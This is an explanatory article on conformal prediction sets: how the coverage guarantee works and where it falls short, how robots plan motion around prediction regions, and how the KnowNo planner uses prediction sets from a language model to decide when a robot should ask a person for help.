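# Conformal prediction sets in robotics and language generation, and what users can do with them

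## What does a conformal prediction set promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single guess with a list of candidates, called the prediction set, and guarantees how often that list contains a right answer. The user chooses this rate in advance, for instance 90%. Users usually want one answer, but on a hard question the method returns two or more without indicating which one to act on.

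Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s onward. It assumes nothing about the model's inner workings and makes only one fairly weak assumption about the data, so it suits neural networks that nobody can analyse directly. The survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) counts 16 computer-science preprints that used the term in 2018 and 224 in 2023.

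### From a guess to a set

Most applications use split conformal prediction, which trains a model on one part of the data and uses the other part to measure how wrong the trained model tends to be. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure for a classifier, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options.

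1. Train the model, or take a finished one, and leave it alone from then on.
2. Collect n fresh cases with known right answers, none of which the model saw in training. This is the calibration set.
3. Give each of these cases a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly the right answer fits the input according to the model. The simplest choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
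4. Choose an error level ε, the share of cases in which the guarantee may fail. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input, score every candidate in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer. For a new input X with right answer Y and prediction set C(X), the promise is P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − ε.

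Suppose there are 19 calibration questions and ε = 0.1. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.82, a candidate passes when 1 minus its probability is at most 0.82, that is, when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.18.

Suppose a new question has five options, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03. The first two pass and enter the prediction set. If the model gives one option 0.90 and the other four share 0.10, the set contains only that one option and is called a singleton. If the model cannot tell the options apart and gives each 0.20, the set contains all five.

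With this simple score, no set in the example can hold more than five options, because six probabilities of 0.18 add up to more than 1. A question with seven equally likely options (about 0.14 each) would get an empty set, which is a miss and counts toward the 10% allowance. Angelopoulos and Bates also describe a different score, with a small adjustment that rules out empty sets.

### Why it works, even with a bad model

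The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though the cards are not independent.

The new question also has a score, based on its right answer. Nobody knows that answer yet, but the proof requires only that the score exists. That makes 20 scores, and under exchangeability the new one is equally likely to have any rank among them. (This ignores ties, which can only raise coverage.) The set contains the right answer exactly when the new score is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score, or equivalently, when it ranks among the lowest 18 of the 20. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%. For any n it is ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉/(n+1), which is at least 1−ε because of the rounding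 up.

The "+1" accounts for the new case, and it matters when there is little data. With ten calibration cases, setting the threshold at the plain 90% mark would mean using the ninth smallest score, for coverage of 9/11, about 82%. The formula gives the tenth score instead, for coverage of 10/11, about 91%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that if no scores tie, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1). With fewer than nine cases and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores, so the threshold becomes infinite and the set includes every candidate.

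The new score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, however good or bad the model is. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) adds that the result holds when the trained model is treated as fixed, so one can calibrate any existing predictor.

The guarantee depends on treating calibration cases and new cases the same way. A model performs better on its training data than on new data, so scores computed on training data are too low, and so is the threshold. A less obvious way to break the guarantee is to build sets from two models and keep those from whichever model had the lower error on the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers to explain why this fails as an exercise. New cases must also continue to resemble the calibration cases. The language-processing survey describes exchangeability as unrealistic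 in many language tasks, and as incompatible with how most text generators work, because each piece of output depends on the pieces before it.

A bad model produces larger prediction sets. If its scores are pure noise, a wrong candidate passes as often as the right one, 18 times in 20, so the set keeps an average of 4.5 out of five options. The 90% guarantee still holds, but it is useless. Confident mistakes can also make the sets much larger. With 19 calibration cases, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is also the second largest, so a single disastrous miss does not set the threshold. But if the model gave the right answer a probability of only 0.01 on two of the 19 questions, the threshold rises to 0.99, and the set then includes every option with a probability of at least 1%.

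People therefore use the size of a set to judge how uncertain the model is. This is often reasonable, but it depends on the score and does not follow from the coverage guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that sets are small on easy inputs and large on hard ones only if the scores roughly rank inputs by how wrong the model is on them. The simple score in the example gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover easy groups of cases too often and hard ones too rarely. A common alternative adds up the probabilities from the most likely option down to the right answer, so it takes the whole spread of probabilities into account.

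Sets with one member deserve particular suspicion, because a model that assigns a probability of 0.90 to a wrong option also produces a one-member set, which looks just like a correct one. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of one member, of two and of more, since overall coverage can be 90% even when coverage is poor in any one of these groups.

### An average over what?

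The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn and all the inputs that might come next. But a user has only one calibration set and one question. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point to applied papers that wrongly describe the resulting sets as "personalized" uncertainty.

Drawing the calibration set fixes the threshold, and with it the coverage on all future questions, which may be above or below 90%. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution (exchangeability is too weak here) and no scores tie, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n+1−l and l, where l is (n+1)ε rounded down. For the 19 questions of the example, this is Beta(18, 2). Its mean is 0.90, as guaranteed, but its standard deviation is about 0.065, and the true coverage has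 roughly a one in twelve chance of being below 80%. With 1,000 calibration cases, Angelopoulos and Bates say coverage typically falls between 0.88 and 0.92, and they suggest using about that many for most purposes. The spread shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times the data.

A user who wants a minimum coverage level for their particular calibration set can get one, with a stated probability, by running the method at a stricter error level. An example is "coverage of at least 90%, with 90% confidence". This guarantee requires enough calibration cases. With 19, the strictest threshold that doesn't keep every possible answer is the largest calibration score, which still leaves a 13.5% chance (0.9 to the 19th power) of coverage below 90%. Reducing that chance to below 10% takes at least 22 cases.

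Conformal prediction does not guarantee a particular person that the set for their question is likely to contain the right answer, though that is the promise they would most like to have. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. The sets always contain the right answer for people in A and never for people in B, so they achieve the promised 90% coverage while being useless to everyone in B.

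No method can usefully guarantee 90% coverage for each input separately without assumptions about the distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from this known result, which Angelopoulos and colleagues prove as follows. Suppose that inputs never repeat exactly, as with a continuous measurement, and that some method has this guarantee under every possible distribution. For any input x and any answer y, however absurd, we can alter the distribution very slightly so that, with some minute probability, the input is exactly x and the answer is y. Under the altered distribution, y is the right answer at x, so the method must include it there at least 90% of the time. But a calibration set of n cases will almost never include the added case, so the method must behave in nearly the same way under the original distribution,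 and the difference vanishes as the alteration shrinks. Since y was arbitrary, the method must include every conceivable answer at least 90% of the time, so for numerical answers the expected length of the set is infinite.

*Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference* (Areces, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that meets the conditional guarantee by ignoring the data and flipping a weighted coin. It returns every possible answer with probability 90% and no answer otherwise. When inputs never repeat, the theorem means that no method with the conditional guarantee can be more informative than this procedure. Questions typed to a chatbot are not strictly continuous measurements, but the same wording recurs so rarely that the practical difficulty is much the same.

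If someone fixes groups in advance and computes a separate threshold from each group's calibration cases, the 90% guarantee holds within every group. This would fix the coverage for group B, provided B has enough calibration cases; with fewer than nine, its sets contain everything. The guarantee is still an average over each group, and finer groups need more data. Areces and colleagues prove that the error in group-wise coverage cannot, in the worst case, shrink faster than √(d/n), where d measures how rich the family of groups is. The other option is to make an assumption about the distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites a method by Zhang and Candès that achieves approximate conditional coverage by assuming that the scores follow a mixture distribution.

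### A set beside a probability

The older way to express uncertainty is a calibrated probability. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. If the model in the worked example were calibrated, the first option, at 0.55, would be right more than twice as often as the second, at 0.25, and neither would be right one time in five. The prediction set lists only the two options. As Hullman and colleagues stress, it gives no measure of how credible each member is, and the best action depends on that and on the stakes. The 90% is also an average over cases, not the probability for this pair. If the model's probabilities were calibrated, the pair would contain the right answer with probability 0.80, and the five-way set with probability 1. The advantage of the set is that its guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities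 are wrong, as those of neural networks often are. Held-out cases can also be used to correct the probabilities themselves. But according to Hullman and colleagues, calibrating them within many overlapping groups at once takes an impractical amount of data when the list of labels is moderately long. Ordinary calibration is an average too, and a useless model can satisfy it. Areces and colleagues note that a yes-or-no predictor that always returns the overall frequency of "yes" is calibrated, though it treats every case alike.

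## How does a robot plan its motion around a prediction set?

A robot that moves among people has to forecast where they will be over the next few seconds, and its forecasts are often wrong. Conformal prediction turns each forecast position into a prediction set, a region that contains the person's real position at a chosen rate. The planner keeps the robot out of the whole region, without anyone reading the set or picking a position from it.

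### From forecast errors to a path

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) starts with a neural network that uses observations of pedestrians to forecast their positions at each of the next T time steps. The nonconformity score is the distance between a pedestrian's forecast and actual positions. With several pedestrians, the score can be the largest of their errors, so that the same radius applies to all of them.

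The calibration set consists of whole trajectories, because independent recordings are exchangeable while successive positions of one walker are not, since each depends on the one before. For each look-ahead time, the usual formula gives a threshold from the sorted errors. The prediction set is the disc around the forecast with this threshold as its radius.

The planner uses model predictive control. At every step it computes the sequence of steering and acceleration commands that minimizes its objective over a short horizon, carries out only the first command, then observes the scene and plans again. The plan must keep the robot's distance from each forecast position at least as large as the safety margin plus the disc's radius. With a margin of 0.5 m and a radius of 0.8 m, the robot plans to stay at least 1.3 m from the forecast. If the pedestrian ends up within 0.8 m of the forecast, the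 robot is still at least 0.5 m from the pedestrian. The robot therefore keeps its margin whenever the discs cover the pedestrians.

Because the robot executes only the first command of each plan, the proof needs only the one-step-ahead discs to hold. A robot that followed its initial plan without re-planning would have to rely on discs for the distant future, which are much larger. In a simulation with three pedestrians, re-planning lowered the path's average penalty, which increased with speed, from 414 to 367.1. The proof also assumes that the planner finds a path satisfying the constraint at every step, so the guarantee no longer applies if no such path exists.

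In that simulation, with 2,000 calibration trajectories and ε = 0.05 over 20 steps, all the discs forecast at the start contained the true positions in 498 of 500 test trajectories. That is 99.6%, above the guaranteed 95%, which suggests the discs were larger than necessary. Lindemann and colleagues then had a car cross an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car broke its safety margin in one of 100 runs, where the theorem allows five on average.

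They count this as confirmation of the theorem, but the car's planner departed from the theorem in three ways, each of which made it less cautious. For each look-ahead time, it used the smallest radius found at any moment of the run. It included slack variables, which let a planner violate a constraint, with a penalty, when it can't find a path. The calibration also allowed for only 30 steps, although the run had 60. The low collision rate is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

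### The cost of many steps

Guaranteeing coverage over a whole trip is harder than guaranteeing it at one time step. Lindemann and colleagues divide the total error level ε evenly over the steps, because the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the separate chances. With 10 steps and a total ε of 0.1, each step gets 0.01. A finite prediction radius then requires at least 99 calibration trajectories, compared with nine for a single step at 0.1. With exactly 99, the radius is the largest error among them. If forecast errors followed the same bell curve in both directions, the 99% disc would have twice the area of the 90% disc.

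Dividing ε = 0.05 equally among the 60 steps of the CARLA run would allow each step a failure probability of 1/1,200. The 1,500 calibration trajectories would be just enough for this, and the largest error at each step would set that step's radius. A 5% chance of coming too close to someone in half a minute of driving is far too high for a real car. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 600,000 calibration trajectories.

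Adding up the chances of failure at each step gives the exact total only if failures at different steps never coincide. They often do, because a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly is off the forecast at the following steps too. If failures always coincided, 1% of 10-step forecasts would contain a failure, instead of the permitted 10%.

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the division by giving each trajectory a single score, the largest of its weighted errors:

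R = max(α₁R₁, …, α_T R_T)

Here R_t is the forecast error at step t and α_t is its weight. If C is the conformal threshold for R, then with probability at least 1 − ε, R_t is at most C/α_t at every step simultaneously. Nine calibration trajectories are again enough for ε = 0.1, and 9,999 are enough for ε = 0.0001, regardless of the number of steps.

The weights matter because forecasts get worse with time. Suppose the typical error is 0.1 m after one step and 1 m after ten. With equal weights, the last step nearly always determines the score, so even the first disc gets a radius of a metre or more. Giving the first step ten times the weight of the last makes its disc ten times narrower than the last one. Cleaveland and colleagues optimise the weights on a separate batch of trajectories, which leaves the calibration set untouched. In their tests on pedestrian forecasts and on altitude forecasts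 for a fighter jet, the regions were much smaller than with the even split.

The region can also change shape. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses ellipsoids, which can be long in the direction a pedestrian is walking and narrow across it.

### When people react to the robot

This method relies on people walking as they did in the calibration recordings. Lindemann and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot's motion does not change the distribution of the pedestrians' trajectories, and they argue that this roughly holds for a car that drives cautiously. But a pedestrian may stop suddenly when a robot comes too close, and the forecast errors then differ from those in the recordings.

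Making new recordings with the robot present doesn't fully solve the problem, because they change the radii, which changes how the robot drives, and people respond to the new driving. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an endogenous distribution shift. His method repeats the cycle of calibrating and driving, and he gives conditions under which it converges. Another approach enlarges the regions until their coverage guarantee holds for every distribution sufficiently close to that of the calibration data, which requires someone to decide in advance how large a change to allow for. Lindemann and colleagues suggest this approach as an extension, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) develops a robust method of this general kind for planning in changed environments.

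Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, instead adjust the regions while the robot moves. The planner keeps a working error level ε_t, which determines the current radius, and updates it after each observation:

ε_{t+1} = ε_t + γ(ε − e_t)

Here e_t is 1 if the last region missed the person and 0 if it contained them, and γ is a learning rate. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045, which enlarges the next region, and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Since the working level stays bounded, the long-run share of misses must approach 10%. This result doesn't depend on how people move, so it also holds when they react to the robot, and it requires no calibration recordings.

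In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. It applies only to the one-step-ahead regions, and only to their coverage averaged over time. At ε = 0.05, a robot could satisfy it even if its regions missed people whenever it was in a crowd, provided that it spent only 5% of its time in crowds and its regions covered everyone in the quiet corridors where it spent the rest. Cleaveland and colleagues consider such averaged guarantees insufficient for self-driving cars.

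Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 runs at each of two error levels. When the planner found a path, the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of runs at ε = 0.025 and in all runs at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.025, it also passed much closer to the frisbee than with the alternative methods, at a little over half the distance kept with a standard Kalman filter. But the planner found a path in only 83.8% and 80.9% of runs, compared with about 97% with the Kalman filter. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to sudden jumps in the size of the regions when the learning rate is too high.

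### When the regions block every path

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) shows how prediction regions can stop a robot in a crowd. When the forecast for one pedestrian fails, the adaptive method enlarges the regions, even if that pedestrian is far away and irrelevant to the robot's path. The enlarged regions can block every route, so the robot stands still, and people sometimes walk into it.

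Their alternative calibrates the planner's decisions without using a prediction set. The planner uses a single weight λ to balance progress toward the goal against distance from people's forecast positions. If the robot came closer to someone than a target distance, λ rises; otherwise it falls. Each change in λ equals the shortfall or surplus multiplied by a learning rate, so the average shortfall over t steps equals the total change in λ divided by t and by the learning rate. As long as λ stays bounded, the average shortfall cannot remain above zero in the long run. The proof bounds λ by assuming that some cautious setting reduces the loss within a fixed number of steps. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) extends the approach to groups of robots.

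Lekeufack and colleagues tested it on one busy scene from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead videos, with a target distance of 2 m. Their robot reached its goal in 16 to 20 seconds, depending on the learning rate. The planner with adaptive regions took 25 to 27 seconds and collided with someone at every learning rate they tried. Their own robot collided only at the lowest of four rates, but its average distance from the nearest person in that run was 3.3 m, well above the target. The guarantee covers average distance, so a robot can meet it and still hit someone. The people were also recorded and could not step aside, so the test gives little evidence of how the method performs around people who react.

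*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) keeps the adaptive regions but checks the path against them after planning. The planner first treats the regions as penalties, so it always has a candidate path. A separate check then accepts the path only if it stays clear of every region. If the path fails, the robot searches a list of fallback manoeuvres for one that passes, such as holding, slowing or turning while braking. If none passes, it brakes and records the step as uncertified.

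The long-run share of steps with too little clearance is then at most the sum of ε, the share of steps on which the robot lost track of a pedestrian or had no certified action, and a correction that shrinks over time. Unlike the earlier theorems, this bound doesn't require that a safe path always exists. It may be weak in a dense crowd, where many steps could go uncertified. The correction shrinks very slowly. With the method's saturation constant set to 1, it would still be about 0.17 after 10,000 steps, which is more than most people would choose for ε. Guo and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a four-legged robot, and report a favourable balance of collision avoidance, task success and efficiency against the methods they compared. They describe this as initial evidence that the system is practical outside simulation.

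### Warning systems

A robot or car can also use conformal prediction to decide when to raise an alarm. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) calibrate only on unsafe situations, such as those in which another car came too close. For each one, they take the distance that a forecasting model had predicted. The alarm sounds when the predicted distance is below a threshold, which they set so that about 95% of these predictions fall below it. The alarm then misses at most about 5% of new unsafe situations. In practice, about 30 unsafe examples are enough. Like the other guarantees, this one is an average over calibration sets. Guaranteeing the 5% limit for one particular calibrated alarm, with 95% confidence, would take at least 59 examples.

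The false alarm rate depends on ε, the number of unsafe examples and how well the forecasts separate unsafe situations from safe ones. On nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings, fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered an alarm. For a simulated robot gripper, Luo and colleagues measured 5% missed failures and 11% false alarms at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.1, they measured 10% missed failures and 4% false alarms. When they replaced the gripper's predictions with random numbers, the limit on missed failures still held, but the system gave false alarms in at least 90% of safe cases.

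### One action for every member

A robot can plan around a prediction set without identifying which member is correct, because a single path can avoid all of them. If the prediction region contains the pedestrian in 95% of cases, a path outside it avoids the pedestrian in at least 95% of cases. The planner doesn't need probabilities for the positions inside the region. A larger region may force the robot to take a detour or wait, but the robot can still avoid the whole region as long as some path remains.

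In many other decisions, no single action suits every option in the set. A robot told to fetch "the bowl" from a table with two bowls cannot carry out the request by avoiding both, and may have to ask which one the person meant. Similarly, avoiding every year in a prediction set does not help someone who wants to know when a treaty was signed.

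## How does a robot use a prediction set to decide when to ask for help?

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced KnowNo, a planner that uses a robot's prediction set to decide when to ask for help. If the set contains exactly one action, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks the person who gave the instruction. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), which extends the idea to teams of robots, credits KnowNo as the first use of conformal prediction to determine when a robot needs a user's help.

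KnowNo's planner is a large language model that reads an instruction and a written description of the scene, then proposes the next step in words. Separate control software carries out the step. Such models often propose wrong steps with high confidence, and people often give ambiguous instructions. In Ren and colleagues' main example, a kitchen robot sees a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, and a person says, "Place the bowl in the microwave, please." The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

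### Planning as a multiple-choice question

Conformal prediction needs a score for every candidate step. The probability of the sentence that describes the step is a flawed score because it depends on the sentence's length and wording. A language model computes this probability by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). Each factor is at most 1, so longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a six-token sentence gets 0.26 and a ten-token sentence gets 0.11, even if both describe equally good steps. Different wordings also split an action's probability. "Open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it" describe the same action, but each sentence gets only a share of its probability.

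KnowNo avoids both problems by prompting the model twice. The first prompt contains examples from other scenes and an instruction to list four next steps that differ in meaning. The software then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. The second prompt contains an instruction to answer with the letter of the correct option. The scores are the probabilities of the five letters, scaled to add up to 1. Every answer is now one token long, so an option's score no longer drops because its description is long.

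In the microwave example, the model gives 0.44 to putting the plastic bowl in the microwave and 0.41 to putting the metal bowl in it. Putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin gets 0.08, and putting the metal bowl in the landfill bin gets 0.03. The unlisted option gets the remaining 0.04.

Ren and colleagues compared letter scores with sentence probabilities on a simulated tabletop, using conformal calibration for both. The results differed most for instructions with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", where the options varied most in length. With sentence probabilities, the robot asked for help in every trial and its sets averaged 4.06 of the five options. With letter scores, it asked in 79% of trials and its sets averaged 2.17 options. When the options were of similar length, it asked in 32% of trials with sentence probabilities and 18% with letter scores.

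Length explains only part of this. A third score, perplexity, corrects for length by averaging over the tokens, but did no better than the raw sentence probability. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format also makes the model's confidence values more accurate. But the letters introduce a bias. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model they also tried, favoured options D and E over A and B. Shuffling the options keeps this bias from consistently favouring one kind of plan, but the scores are still less accurate.

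### From coverage to completed tasks

For calibration, Ren and colleagues sample 400 scenarios, each with a scene, an instruction and the goal the person has in mind. The model generates options for each scenario, and someone marks the correct one. The nonconformity score is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the correct option. In the microwave example, the threshold is 0.79, so an option enters the prediction set if its probability is at least 0.21. Both the plastic and the metal option qualify, so the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" The person chooses plastic, and the robot goes ahead.

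At ε = 0.15, the usual formula sets the threshold at the 341st smallest of the 400 scores. Ren and colleagues want 99% confidence that their particular calibration set gives at least 85% coverage. By the Beta distribution described earlier, this requires using the 357th smallest score instead, which corresponds to an error level of about 0.11. The higher threshold makes the robot ask for help more often.

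The user chooses the error tolerance ε to suit the job. For example, a user would set a much lower tolerance for a surgical robot than for a robot that cleans a living room (Princeton Engineering, 2024).

Coverage also guarantees a minimum task success rate, provided the person answers correctly and the robot can execute the step. If the set contains only the correct option, the robot carries it out. If it also contains other options, the robot asks and the person picks the correct one. The task therefore fails only when the set lacks the correct option, which happens in at most a fraction ε of cases.

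This argument depends on the fifth option, "an option not listed here", which is the correct answer when none of the model's four proposals is what the person wants. Without it, the set would always miss the correct answer in those scenes. When the set includes this option, the person can tell the robot what to do instead. A set that contains only this option is an exception to the rule of acting on singletons, because it gives the robot nothing to carry out.

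Some failures are much worse than others, but the guarantee limits only their total rate. If the set contains several options and all of them are wrong, the person sees this and halts the robot. If the set contains only one option and it is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking. A robot could meet a target of 85% and still act on a wrong option without asking in the other 15% of cases.

The robot's errors may also fall on the same people. In one kitchen trial, a Coke and a Sprite sat on a counter above two drawers, and the robot was told to "Put the soda in the drawer." The instruction has four readings, but the prediction set contained only "open the top drawer and put the coke in it", so the robot acted without asking. The person happened to want that. Ren and colleagues present the case as an example of the model's bias toward the top drawer. Someone who keeps soda in the other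 drawer could get the wrong result every time, and the robot could still meet its target on average over all tasks.

### Plans with several steps

Many tasks take more than one decision, and each action changes the scene for the next, so the steps of a task are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences, and score each one by the lowest probability the model assigned to the correct option at any step. If the correct options in a three-step task had probabilities of 0.70, 0.35 and 0.60, the sequence scores 0.35. The 400 sequence scores then determine a cut-off c in the usual way, and the prediction set contains all sequences that score at least c.

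The robot cannot list these sequences at the start, because it hasn't yet seen the later scenes. But it doesn't have to, since for T steps with probabilities p₁, …, p_T,

min(p₁, …, p_T) ≥ c exactly when p_t ≥ c at every step t.

The robot can therefore apply the same cut-off to each step as it arrives. If c is 0.30, the example sequence is in the sequence-level set, and the correct option at each of its three steps is in that step's set. With probability at least 1 − ε, the correct option is in the set at every step of the task. Cleaveland and colleagues used the same technique for pedestrian forecasts, scoring each trajectory by its largest weighted error.

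This guarantee holds even though the robot's actions affect which scenes it sees later. The calibration sequences contain the scenes that follow from correct actions, so a new task resembles them as long as the robot acts correctly. A wrong action may lead to scenes unlike any in the calibration set, but by then the task has already failed.

Using the lowest probability across a task's steps makes the robot ask for help more often. That probability is usually well below a typical one, so the cut-off falls and the prediction sets grow. If misses at different steps were independent, 75% coverage over a three-step task would require about 91% coverage at each step.

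Sometimes more than one option is acceptable. A person who asks for a soda may be happy with either a Coke or a Sprite. Calibration uses the acceptable option with the highest probability, and the set contains that option at the promised rate. In a one-step task, the person can choose any acceptable option in the set. In a longer task, their choice affects the later steps, and the calibration sequences always followed the acceptable option with the highest probability. The robot therefore lists the options in order of probability and asks the person to choose the first acceptable one. Suppose three blocks may go in any order and the person would rather start with the green one. If the blue one is higher on the list, the proof applies only if they choose blue.

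### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues used PaLM-2L, a Google language model from 2023, for most of their experiments. In the simulated experiment, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table, with 200 trials per method for each type of ambiguity. Some instructions used odd names for objects, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. Others were vague about numbers, or about positions, such as "next to the green bowl" when the person had a particular side in mind. KnowNo came closest overall to the 85% target. It asked for help in 18% of trials with odd names, 79% with vague numbers and 69% with vague positions.

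The main alternative, Simple Set, uses the same letter probabilities without calibration. It adds options in order of probability until their sum exceeds 1 − ε. KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set for the same success rate, up to 24% less in the more ambiguous settings. Prompting the model to label its own plan "certain" or "uncertain" was competitive with KnowNo at some success levels, but users cannot set a target with it. Running the model with 20 different prompts and counting how often it chose each option was competitive at the higher error levels, but took 20 times as much computation.

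The two main hardware experiments used a fixed arm that sorted toy food and a mobile robot in an office kitchen. For the sorting task, Ren and colleagues drew three items from a collection of 28. The arm had to put items a simulated person liked on a blue plate and the rest on a green plate, but the prompt included only some of the person's preferences. The kitchen robot fetched objects, put them in drawers or threw them away. Some of its instructions were clear, others were ambiguous, and some could lead to unsafe actions. In the table, "plan success" means the robot chose the right steps, and "task success" means it also executed them.

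| Experiment and method | 1 − ε | Plan success | Task success | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 58% | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting, no help | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 76% | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

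Simple Set has lower values of 1 − ε because Ren and colleagues tuned it in simulation until its plan success matched KnowNo's. When they set 1 − ε to 75% for the sorting task, it asked for help at 87% of steps. So the uncalibrated method can reach the same success rate, but someone first has to find the right setting by trial, which is an informal kind of calibration. It also asks for help more often than KnowNo and has no guarantee.

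### Meeting the target by asking

The robot asked at least one question in 46 of KnowNo's 50 sorting trials. If each toy takes one step, it asked about 1.7 questions to sort three toys. About a quarter of the trials still failed.

The guarantee doesn't prevent this. A robot that put all five options in every set and asked at every step would have perfect coverage but be useless. Meeting the target is therefore weak evidence that a planner is good. The number of questions per additional success is more informative. In the kitchen, 67 questions per 100 trials raised plan success from 62 to 87, or about 2.7 questions per additional success. In the sorting task, about 174 questions per 100 trials raised it from 41 to 76, or about five per additional success. These ratios are rough because the figures with and without help come from separate runs. For most of the kitchen robot's remaining questions,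 its first choice would have been right anyway.

Still, a high help rate can be appropriate. The prompt for the sorting task doesn't mention tomatoes or waffles, so the model has to guess where they go from a few other foods. The simulated person prefers healthy food but dislikes peaches, an exception no planner could work out from the general pattern. In another experiment with a two-armed robot, Ren and colleagues deliberately made every instruction ambiguous. The robot asked for help in 92% of cases and chose the right plan in 84%. A better language model could not have removed most of those questions, because only the person had the missing information.

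In the microwave example, by contrast, *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) treats the instruction as one that becomes clear once the planner considers safety. On this view, the robot doesn't need to ask whether to use the metal or the plastic bowl, and the model gave the metal bowl 0.41 because it doesn't know enough about microwaves. A prediction set does not separate this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about what the person wants, although a better model would reduce only the first. Liang and colleagues therefore propose counting how often the robot asks when the instruction was clear and how often it acts wrongly without asking, since the help rate shows neither.

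Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) built *AmbiK*, a dataset for testing whether robots ask for help in the right cases. It pairs 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions with clear versions of the same tasks. For example, a robot should ask which mug to use when there is a glass one and a ceramic one, but not whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. They tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods. All three struggled, and they concluded that a language model's raw probabilities are probably a poor measure of uncertainty. This doesn't contradict the coverage theorem, because a robot's prediction sets can include the right option as often as promised even if the robot asks unnecessary questions.

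The robot asks for help more often when its planner's probabilities are poor. With GPT-3.5 as the planner in the kitchen scenarios, plan success was again 87%, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. Because the software shuffles the options, the correct one is labelled A or B about two times in five, and GPT-3.5 tended to give those letters too little probability. Prediction sets grow to preserve coverage when a model is weak, so the user has to answer more questions.

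A version of PaLM-2L that Google had tuned to follow instructions reduced the average set from 2.22 options to 1.86, but its help rate was also 67%. It mostly shrank sets of three or four options, and a set of two still leads to a question. Ren and colleagues prove that KnowNo's sets have the smallest possible average size if the model's probabilities are correct, and they describe this as minimal help. But average size does not determine the number of questions. A set of one and a set of three have the same average size as two sets of two, but cause one question instead of two. Ren and colleagues leave reducing the number of questions directly to future work, and later work on planners, including *CoFineLLM* (2025), addresses this.

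### What the guarantee takes for granted

The proof and the experiments both assume that the person always answers correctly. Under that assumption, plan success in a one-step task is the same as coverage. The experiments confirm that the theorem works in practice, but they don't show how well real people answer a robot's questions. If a person answered one question in 20 incorrectly, the kitchen robot could fail about three more tasks in every 100, and the sorting robot about nine more. The person must also know what they want. Someone who doesn't know that metal is dangerous in a microwave might reply that either bowl is fine.

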